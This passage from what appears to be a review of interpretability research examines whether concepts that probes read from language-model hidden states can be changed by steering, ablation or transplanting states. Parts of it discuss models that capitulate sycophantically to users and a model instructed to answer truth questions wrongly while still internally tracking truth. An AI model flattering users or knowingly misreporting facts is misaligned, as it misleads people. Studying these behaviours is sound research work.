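These edits mainly affect questions about invented entities, even though every prompt received the same vector. The vector therefore could not have supplied information about which entities were real. The edit can still be selective if the model's scores already lean further towards refusal for invented entities, because a push of fixed size then takes only those questions over the threshold. A constant vector repairs every answer in Ravulapalli and Chadha's example for the same reason. On this reading, the edit makes the model more likely to act on a distinction that its output scores already reflect,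 without adding any knowledge about Norlandia.

### Refusals that only begin

A model may start its response with a refusal but not end with one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined this in Qwen3-1.7B with questions that the model either refused to answer or got wrong. A probe on the hidden state before the first generated word predicted which would happen, with accuracy 7.4 points higher than the best predictor based on the question alone.

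Kazei then pushed the hidden state along three directions: one from the probe, one from a sparse autoencoder feature and one optimised directly to produce refusals. The angles between them ranged from 50° to 81°. A push along any of the three, no longer than the hidden state itself, turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like a refusal, usually with "As". Only about a third of these replies went on to refuse, and the rest returned to answering the question.

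Kazei got the same rate of one in three by forcing the reply to start with the refusal opener, without editing the hidden state, so the edit seems to have done little beyond changing the opening. In Gemma 2 2B, 30–40% of the refusal openings led to full refusals when the added vector was shorter than the hidden state, and 87% did when it was longer. A longer vector may therefore affect more than the first word in that model.

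Pushing Qwen in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, while correct answers stayed correct. The directions thus control whether the model attempts an answer, but they don't appear to change the facts it draws on.

### Output language

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) reports the largest effects from adding a readout direction, in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. To find a direction for a pair of languages, such as English and Chinese, Srivastav recorded hidden states for 10,000 to 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and computed their principal components. The language axis is the component along which the two languages differ most relative to their spread. It was computed only from recorded states, so the fitting did not favour directions that change the output.

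Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B answered the English prompts almost entirely in English. When Srivastav added the axis at layer 18, scaled to five times the average distance between the languages, 99.4% of the characters in the replies were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector lowered it only to 86.6%.

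Steering worked to some extent in all the models, but the best layers varied with the model and the pair of languages. Steering towards English worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it. In a sweep over layers and strengths with Qwen 3.5-9B, steering towards English produced non-repetitive English in 82.5% of replies, while steering towards Chinese produced non-repetitive Chinese in 6.6%. Strong edits in the last quarter of the network often made a model repeat itself, so a reply can be mostly in the target language and still have broken down into repetition.

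To see whether a change of language affects what a model can do, Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 easy science questions:

| Condition | Right answers | Replies with a valid final answer | Replies with Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt asks for Chinese | 85.5% | 99% | 70.5% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87% | 98% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | 100% |

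Under moderate steering, 92.5% of the replies with a valid final answer were correct. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from broken formatting, though the 26 questions without a valid answer may have been harder than average. Longer replies preserved facts less reliably. A language model compared 18 successful Chinese-to-English replies with the unsteered versions and judged that 13 kept the facts and two contradicted them.

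The language of a reply may be unusually easy to change by adding a direction, because the same shift is useful at every word and the model can already express most answers in either language. The edit therefore only has to change the form of the content the model supplies.

### Correct answers

A direction for correctness would be more useful for repairing wrong answers, but its effects are much smaller. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish right from wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Qwen2-7B. They then added the probe's weight vector at every token while the model answered 617 other TruthfulQA questions.

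The model's error rate was 56% without an edit, 52% with the strongest push towards correctness and 61% with the strongest push away from it. The difference between the two pushes was 9.1 points, whereas a random direction lowered the error rate by 0.8 points. Across six models, the difference between the two pushes ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

These results show that the direction affects the output, but less than half of Qwen's 9.1 points is improvement. An error rate near 56% on 617 questions has a standard error of two points, so a four-point fall is modest evidence, even if comparing the same questions makes it somewhat stronger. The model could also make fewer errors without giving more right answers, by replying vaguely. Li and colleagues scored informativeness separately for this reason.

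The direction also depends on the dataset used to train the probe. For Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.66 on three other datasets, far below its score on TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together raised the average to 0.905, but Cho and colleagues did not test whether steering also transfers.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) looked for a correctness direction in Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. A probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758. Some of this performance could reflect question difficulty, but given one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

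Kirin chose steering directions in seven ways:

- the probe's weights
- a rescaled version of the probe's direction
- the difference of means between successful and failed attempts
- the gradient of a probe's score
- three small trained modules, one derived from a classifier, one trained to raise the right answer's logit and one trained by reinforcement learning

Each intervention changed the model's text, but none consistently raised its success on new questions. The module trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. Tests this small would easily miss a four-point gain, so these results don't conflict with those for TruthfulQA.

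Adding a correctness direction probably won't help much in general, because a correctness probe estimates whether an attempt will succeed without identifying the right answer. In Kirin's test, for example, a logic question can be answered "True", "False" or "Unknown", and the probe doesn't indicate which is right. Moving the hidden state towards "this will succeed" also doesn't supply a missing step in the proof. By contrast, a probe for the location of Lena's ticket has two values, each corresponding to a particular answer. Correctness probes are better suited to choosing among answers the model has already produced.

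### Agreement with opinions and with facts

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* reports a mixed result from adding a vector to the hidden states of Llama 3 8B. The vector is the model's average hidden state before it disagrees with a user minus the average before it agrees. The test topics included opinions on which the model agreed with both sides, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Adding the vector at layer 8 cut agreement with these opinions by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14%.

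The unedited rates of agreement were similar, at 93% for the opinions and 96% for the facts. The study treats the unequal drops as a puzzle, since the vector's projections onto the two sets of hidden states were nearly equal. But similar rates can come from very different gaps between the logits for "yes" and "no". Suppose "yes" leads by 4 logits for pets and by 10 for the shape of the Earth. The model will say "yes" at least 98% of the time in both cases, but a shift of 6 logits towards "no" will reverse only the answer about pets.

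Steering lowered agreement with correct facts more when the prompt did not ask the model to act as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, half the steering strength lowered this agreement from 100% to 70%. A user would see the model deny more true statements, although the edit probably changed its tendency to agree and not its knowledge of the Earth.

The experiment is a weak test of whether the distinction between deference and factual agreement is writable, because the vector separates agreement from disagreement, and adding it changed agreement. A fairer test would add a direction fitted to separate deferential from factual agreement. The evidence that the distinction is readable also has a weakness. The deferential examples were mostly about taste and the factual ones about science and history, so some of the difference between their hidden states could come from the topic.

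### A readable variable that left bets unchanged

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied how a language model represents whether an outcome has been settled, a variable from behavioural economics. In experiments, people tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled, which is called the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of stories that differed in whether the outcome was still open. They computed a direction as the difference between the two versions' mean hidden states at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In new pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction 91% of the time, and 81% of the time when the stories ended by asking the model to place a bet or choose a level of risk.

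They added the direction at the last token while the model chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. The median change in both choices was zero at every strength, whether the push was towards "settled" or "open". The mean wager rose by 7 francs with a push of 50 units towards "settled" and by 12 francs with an equal push towards "open", so reversing the push didn't reverse even these small average changes.

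Walsh and Barkett suggest that the model represents whether an outcome is settled but doesn't use this when choosing numbers. The unedited model's behaviour supports this, since pairs with a larger difference along the direction did not have a larger difference in wagers (correlation 0.07). If the wagers don't depend on the variable, changing it should not affect them, so even a successful edit would produce this null result.

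But the edit may not have changed the variable much either. In a separate check, Walsh and Barkett had the model classify each story as "realized" or "paper". A push of 100 units raised the share of "realized" labels only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near chance. This evidence is rough, because the check used a slightly different direction and some prompts accidentally repeated the instructions. Still, if an edit barely changes the answers to a direct question about the variable, it is a weak test of whether the variable affects bets. Walsh and Barkett argue that even a weak edit should have moved bets in opposite directions when its sign was reversed, but an edit too weak to affect bets would not. They also tested only one layer.

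### Directions that steer but read poorly

A vector can also change the output even when it is a poor detector. The refusal direction of Galeone and colleagues distinguished invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7, yet adding almost the same direction raised refusals from 12 out of 20 to 16 in their sweep. Adding vectors for refusal words makes a refusal more likely whether or not the model has detected that the entity is invented.

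Adding the unembedding's vector for "blue" to the last hidden state works even when the story never says where the ticket is. This contradicts the rule proposed in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) that no steering method can work at a layer if even a small neural network can't recover the concept from the hidden states there. The rule may still hold for vectors computed from those same hidden states, since a difference of means can't capture a concept that is absent from them.

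### Angles as a predictor

Trying every variable, layer and strength is slow, so several researchers have looked for a measurement that predicts which edits will work. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detecting and steering directions does not. With a detector fitted to hidden states, the cosine for code fences was close to chance, as it was for invented entities, even though the model's use of fences is completely steerable. The cosine was nearly the same in Gemma 2 9B (0.13) as in the 2B model (0.12), but the 9B model resisted the same edit.

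The formula for small edits explains why, because the angle that matters is the one between the added direction and g, the gradient of the output score. Two directions on opposite sides of g, each 40° from it, are 80° apart and have the same effect. This is one way Kazei's three refusal directions could be so far apart and still do the same thing. Many directions can also detect the same variable. For example, the two detectors of invented entities, one built from words and one from hidden states, were 83° apart.

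Kirin tested the related idea that the edits failed because they couldn't reach the directions that matter for success. The direction separating right from wrong continuations had 1.8% of its squared length in the space the edits covered, compared with an expected 1.4% for a random direction and an average of 2.3% for directions fitted to shuffled labels. The data, which included only eight right continuations, don't support this idea.

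As an alternative to the angle, Galeone and colleagues suggest checking whether the direction that steers a model's output for a variable also detects that variable. Steering directions detected code fences well (AUROC near 1) and invented entities poorly (about 0.7). This comparison rests on only two variables. The check also requires a direction already known to steer, so an experimenter can't use it to find out in advance whether one exists.

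### Readability through the model's own unembedding

Billa instead uses the logit lens as a predictor, measuring at each layer the share of prompts where the lens ranks the right next word first.

Billa compared the accuracy of the lens with the effect of adding a direction for 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and closely matched prompts. For each concept, Billa added a difference-of-means vector towards one answer and recorded how much that answer's probability rose. In five models of up to 8 billion parameters, the lens's peak accuracy across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise. Continents, for example, had a peak accuracy of 0.70 and a rise in probability of 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. Concepts about odd and even numbers usually had a peak accuracy below 0.05 and a rise below 0.01.

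The lens also helped to choose which layer to steer. In Gemma 2 2B, it found nothing in layers 0–15, and steering there had no effect. Steering at layer 22 turned "Big Ben is located in" into a sentence about "the heart of Paris, France". Logistic probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy did not show where steering would work. On four of five sets of prompts, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect, but on the fifth, about geography, it gave 0.1%.

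This works because a vector added late in the network passes through few further layers, so the gradient g for a word's logit is close to that word's unembedding vector. The lens shows whether the hidden states are organised along such vectors. The measure is therefore closer to g·d than the angle between two arbitrary directions is.

A good part of the correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't read at all and that hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three other models. One exception to the pattern is a gender concept with a lens accuracy of 0.50, for which steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a high starting probability of about 0.4, which is not fully convincing, since 0.4 leaves plenty of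 room to rise.

The method may not extend beyond single-word answers. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the vector used to steer against agreement had its largest effect at layer 8 of 32 and almost none at layer 24. Srivastav could switch Qwen from English to Spanish at layers 5–7. A rule that favours late layers would probably have missed both effects.

A more basic problem for write-back is that high lens accuracy mostly identifies concepts the model already expresses. When Gemma answered a prompt correctly, the lens was right 47% to 95% of the time at the best layer, depending on the kind of prompt. When Gemma answered wrongly, the lens was right at most 17% of the time. The steering test also pushed the model towards wrong answers, such as "Paris" for Big Ben, so a good score shows that an experimenter can replace one answer with another, but not that the hidden states contain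 a right answer worth writing.

### Probe quality as a predictor

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that give a right answer and then switch to a wrong one when the user objects. For each model, they fitted a difference-of-means direction between replies that switched and replies that held firm, comparing only replies to the same question. They propose that a direction matters only if its probe performs clearly better than statistical significance requires, and they set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 in advance for a usable direction.

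They then removed the direction at every layer in three models, so the experiment tests whether the models use it rather than whether adding it works:

| Model | AUROC | Threshold for significance | Change in switches to a wrong answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

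All three directions are statistically significant, but only the one with the best probe had a clear effect. Adding that direction made Qwen2.5-7B about a quarter less likely to abandon a correct answer. This changed how firmly the model stuck to its earlier answers, but the study gives no evidence that the model gained knowledge.

Three models are too few to establish a rule, especially when they also differ in size and family. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so the data don't show that removing its direction had less effect than in the larger Qwen. The contrast with Llama is clearer, although Llama got stuck repeating itself in 13% of its replies, both with and without the edit.

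Across variables, a good probe does not guarantee that steering will work. The difference of means for invented entities had a perfect AUROC but steered the wrong way, and Billa's probes were accurate in early layers where steering did nothing. Probe quality might still help rule out directions within one behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil predict that removing the direction in Qwen2.5-14B, where the AUROC is 0.720, should have no effect. That experiment would test this possibility, but they postponed it because of its cost.

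## Removing information and transplanting whole states

Researchers can also test a probe's findings by removing the information the probe reads or by replacing the whole hidden state with one from another run. Neither method requires pushing hidden states along the probe's direction.

### Amnesic probing

After an experimenter removes one probe's direction, a new probe can often find the same information along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the removal. They trained a linear probe, projected its directions out of the hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left. They stopped when a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

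They did this for six properties at the last layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without an edit, it was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction, random directions |
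|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

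A probe can read phrase boundaries from the hidden states, but removing them did not lower performance. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered it by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by less than five. Removing grammatical relations lowered it by 87 points, but deleting 738 random directions out of 768 does nearly as much damage, so the result is much less clear than the size of the loss suggests.

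Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and how much removing that property harms the model (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the lack of correlation.

In a version of the test where BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing the coarse part of speech lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "a" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT then predicted words with the wrong part of speech, such as "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a". Removing random directions instead left its accuracy on determiners at 84%. This is good evidence that BERT uses the part of speech to choose function words.

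The finding that removing phrase boundaries does no harm applies to one layer and one task. When BERT had to guess hidden words, the same removal lowered its score by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, slightly more than the random control did. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers lowered the score most.

### Copies and backups

If removing information doesn't change the output, the model may still use that information, because it may have another copy. Suppose two tokens in Lena's story each carry the ticket's location s, where +1 means "blue" and −1 means "red". The model's score is the sum of the two copies, 2s. Deleting one copy leaves a score of s, which has the same sign, so no answer changes even though the model was using both copies. An experimenter who measured the score instead of the answer would see it halve.

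Sometimes removing information doesn't even change the score. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point to a possible reason. Networks can have backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when an experimenter disables another part of the network.

Information can also return after it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no words masked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Removal by repeated linear probing erases only what a linear probe can decode, and a later layer can make the rest linearly decodable again. If removal in a middle layer doesn't change the output, this is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, unless a newly trained probe also fails in the layers after it.

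This objection is weaker at the last layer. BERT predicts each word from that word's final hidden state alone, so copies of the information in other tokens can't help. The result for phrase boundaries is therefore fairly convincing for that layer.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed parts of a probe's direction instead of the whole direction. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly when asked whether statements about cities, inventors and other topics were true. A truth direction at layer 20 still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

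The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, each of which has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one. They subtracted fᵢdᵢ for chosen sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

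Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. With 16 features in every set, the differences are smaller:

| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features with the largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
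| 16 features with the largest gradient | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |

When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

The last row of the table shows that the model's answers depend on the probe's direction, so the model uses the information that the probe reads. The finding is narrower than the paper's title. A feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score, but ranking features by alignment leaves out fᵢ, the feature's activation. The set in the top row was chosen by this full contribution, without any information about the model's output, and it had the largest effect of the sets of 16. Knowing what the probe reads was therefore enough to find features that affect the model's answers, as long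 as their activations were taken into account.

Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Setting a feature to zero removes its average value along with its variation between statements, so it can act like steering with a constant vector. Replacing each feature with its average would be a better test of whether the model uses the variation. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal didn't make the model more honest either.

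### Transplants from a chain of reasoning

Removing information can show that a model needs it, while transplanting a hidden state tests whether that state contains enough to produce the right answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on 1,319 school mathematics problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. In the donor run, the model reasoned step by step. In the recipient run, it was given the same problem and told to answer with only the final number. The researchers replaced the hidden state of the recipient's last prompt token with that of one reasoning token from the same layer of the donor run, then let the model continue writing. They repeated this for every reasoning token at every other layer.

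| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with only the final number | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Right answers with step-by-step reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Problems that at least one transplant solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row counts a problem as solved if any of a very large number of transplants worked. A single transplant into Llama succeeded about 20% of the time in early layers and 30% in later ones.

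As a control, the researchers replaced the donor state with a random vector of the same length in about 65,000 successful transplants from 100 problems. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer, so most successes depend on the content of the state. But the right comparison for the 99.5% figure is the share of problems that at least one random vector solves. The paper doesn't report that share, which could be high with about 650 attempts per problem.

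A transplant can also succeed without carrying the answer. After the edit, Llama's replies with full step-by-step reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, while those with only a final answer were right 10.8% of the time, close to the 8.7% without any edit. Early states, which preceded most of the calculation, worked better than late ones. When the reply could be long, Llama solved 80% of the problems with the best single combination of position and layer, close to what it achieves when asked to reason. The transplanted state may often act much like the instruction "think step by step", leading the model to solve the problem itself.

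Llama's own reasoning had ended in a wrong answer on 211 of the paper's problems, but for 205 of them at least one state from that failed reasoning led to the right answer when transplanted. One problem asks how long a plane needs to fly another 2,000 miles if it flies 1,200 miles in 3 hours. Llama originally found 5 hours and then wrongly subtracted 3. After the researchers transplanted the state at the word "Rate" from that attempt, the model redid the calculation and stopped at 5 hours. Successes like this could come from a second attempt at the problem rather than from a solution hidden in the state.

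Short replies give a cleaner test because they leave little room for new reasoning. When replies were under 25 tokens, transplanted states from the last quarter of the reasoning did best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer. Some late states probably carry the answer, but not in a predictable place.

### Transplants between images

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* applies transplants to models that read pictures of cards and must choose a set that meets several conditions, such as a budget and mutual compatibility. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 8,000 single cards correctly but picked a valid set from eight cards only 5.75% of the time. Across four models, probes predicted with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 whether a card belonged to the solution.

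The researchers made pairs of inputs that differed in one card outside the solution. In the altered version, that card looked attractive but was still incompatible with the others, so the solution stayed the same. They kept the pairs for which the model answered only the original correctly. Then they replaced the hidden states of all prompt tokens at one layer of the failed run with those from the original run. In a control, the replacement states came from a different problem that the model had also solved.

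| Layer (numbered 0 to 35) | Original of the same problem | Different problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 0% |
| 24 | 87.9% | not given |
| 27 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

These are recovery rates for 99 pairs with four cards each. The control shows that transplanting a state from an arbitrary successful run is not enough for recovery. But recovery at layer 0 is almost guaranteed, because replacing every prompt state there is nearly the same as giving the model the original picture.

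At layer 24, replacing only the image tokens raised recovery by 37 points over the control, and replacing only the other tokens raised it by 36. Replacing only the other tokens had no benefit in the earliest layers, so information from the picture had apparently spread to the text tokens by layer 24. By layer 27, the transplant came too late to help, possibly because the answer tokens, which the researchers didn't replace, had already drawn on the failed run's states in earlier layers. In four other models, the advantage over the control also shrank with depth, but at different points, and those groups had at most 60 pairs.

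A successful transplant of this kind shows that the replaced states can carry the answer. As with the last-token replacements in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, it doesn't show that the failed run had the information, because the donor run had already solved the problem. Transplants do add to the probe's evidence by narrowing down where to try write-back. If even the complete states of a successful run can't repair an answer at a given layer, a readout direction is unlikely to repair it there.

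### A check that should succeed

An edit may have no effect because the model doesn't use the information or because the edit could not have changed anything. To tell these apart, an experimenter can apply the same edit where it ought to work. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, ran this check on Qwen3.5-4B, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They steered hidden states at layer 20 along the gradient of a probe's preference for a chosen candidate, with a vector 40% as long as the hidden state. If the method works, steering just before the model writes its answer should change that answer.

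The edit changed none of 400 answers. It did affect the network, since at other positions it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. But the method failed even here, so its failures elsewhere can't show anything. Han and colleagues therefore labelled the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion. Walsh and Barkett's null result for wagers has a similar weakness, because their edit barely changed the model's answers to a direct question about the variable.

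In a follow-up, Han and colleagues took the whole layer-20 state from just before the model named one candidate and put it where the model was about to name another in the same reasoning text. The model then named the donor's candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the donor state came from a random position. Noise of the same size had almost no effect. The edit can therefore control the next name, although the researchers point out that this is close to expected, because the state before a name has to contain whatever produces it. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

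The same study includes positive checks on probes. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, where guessing gives 18.6%. To test whether the probe could have found the final answer, the researchers added a vector for the right candidate to each hidden state and retrained the probe. It then reached 97.5% with the full vector and 31.7% with a tenth of it. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that form, but the model might encode its answer differently. On multiple-choice questions, with another model and another kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned, so the low score isn't typical of all settings.

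In a later comparison, some probes had a higher loss at the end of training than at the start. Han and colleagues reported no accuracy for those experiments, because a probe that has not learned its task provides no evidence about what the hidden states contain.

### Edits that wake an unused pathway

The opposite error is to take a successful edit as proof that the model normally uses the edited direction. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen when an experimenter swaps one component of a hidden state between two runs, as in the tests on birth years and grammar. Their smallest example has an input x, a hidden state (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate doesn't affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

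Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been x = 5. The direction combines the first coordinate, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second, which affects the output but doesn't normally vary. The swap uses the variation in the first coordinate to change the second, which changes the output.

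Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to the other person, so the next word should be "Mary". The model represents which name came first. They used DAS, which fits a direction to the model's outputs, to find one direction for this variable inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 internal numbers but passes on only 768, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions can't affect the rest of the model.

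| What they swapped | MLP: lead removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: lead removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All the numbers at that place | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

"Lead removed" is the average reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one, in logits, so 100% means a tie. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, which can't reach the output, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. The disconnected part there is the part that the three attention heads that mainly copy the name can't read. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with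 random numbers, so what the MLP had learned can't explain that effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They repeated the GPT-2 experiment and flipped about 70% of the answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP, so the two teams agree on the facts. In their view, flipping 4% is a failure to find anything, and the lead in logits is a misleading measure because it can halve without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three effects of this size would together reverse that answer.

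The reply also criticises a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, for fitting each direction to one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part makes good directions fail the test. In the small example, the third coordinate clearly carries the signal, yet after the removal they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This number depends on a choice of scale. With the remaining direction rescaled to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 and the third coordinate passes. But (1, 1, 0) passes as well, because only one direction affects the output of such a small network. So the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in that example at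 either scale. The whole-MLP swap and the random weights are stronger evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2.

The remaining disagreement is about description. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out, and the swap would then only separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because the same would have to be true of every MLP between two components that exchange information. On either description, in the unedited model the MLP as a whole passes on almost no information about the names. A firmer conclusion would require a network whose correct internal variables are known, such as a small one trained for the purpose.

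A normally unused pathway is not necessarily a problem for write-back, as long as the output follows the decoded value on new items. Makelov and colleagues also examined a method that changes a fact in a model by editing the weights of one MLP. In GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated these edits with changes along a single direction, and the changes stopped working once they removed the disconnected part of that direction. A normally unused pathway would explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, which had puzzled earlier researchers.

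## Small models whose correct internal variables are known

For a small network trained on a game or an artificial language, researchers know which variables it should track and exactly what it should output after an edit. The rules define the variables, and a short program can compute their true values and the output that would be right if a value were different. Researchers rarely know these things for a large language model.

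### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is only the list of squares played, not the state of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

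Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. To change one square, say from white to black, the researchers adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified that square as black. They repeated this at each later layer and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board.

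If the changed board has N legal moves, the error count is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same measure for a simpler edit, which adds a linear probe's direction to the hidden states.

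| Edit | Change to the board | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a nonlinear probe | One square, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent on a nonlinear probe | One square, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

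Each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal move included and once as a legal move missed, so 0.10 errors per board means one wrong move in every 20 boards. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), a later study of such edits, uses only board changes that alter the set of legal moves, because otherwise an edit with no effect could pass the test.

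These experiments show that the board is writable. They are much stronger evidence than a shift towards one favoured answer would be, because the edit has to produce the right set of moves for each board. But the experimenter chose the new board each time, and the network almost always predicted legal moves before the edit, so the experiments don't test whether writing a decoded board back can correct a mistake.

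### Mine and theirs

Nanda and colleagues could use simple addition because they labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white.

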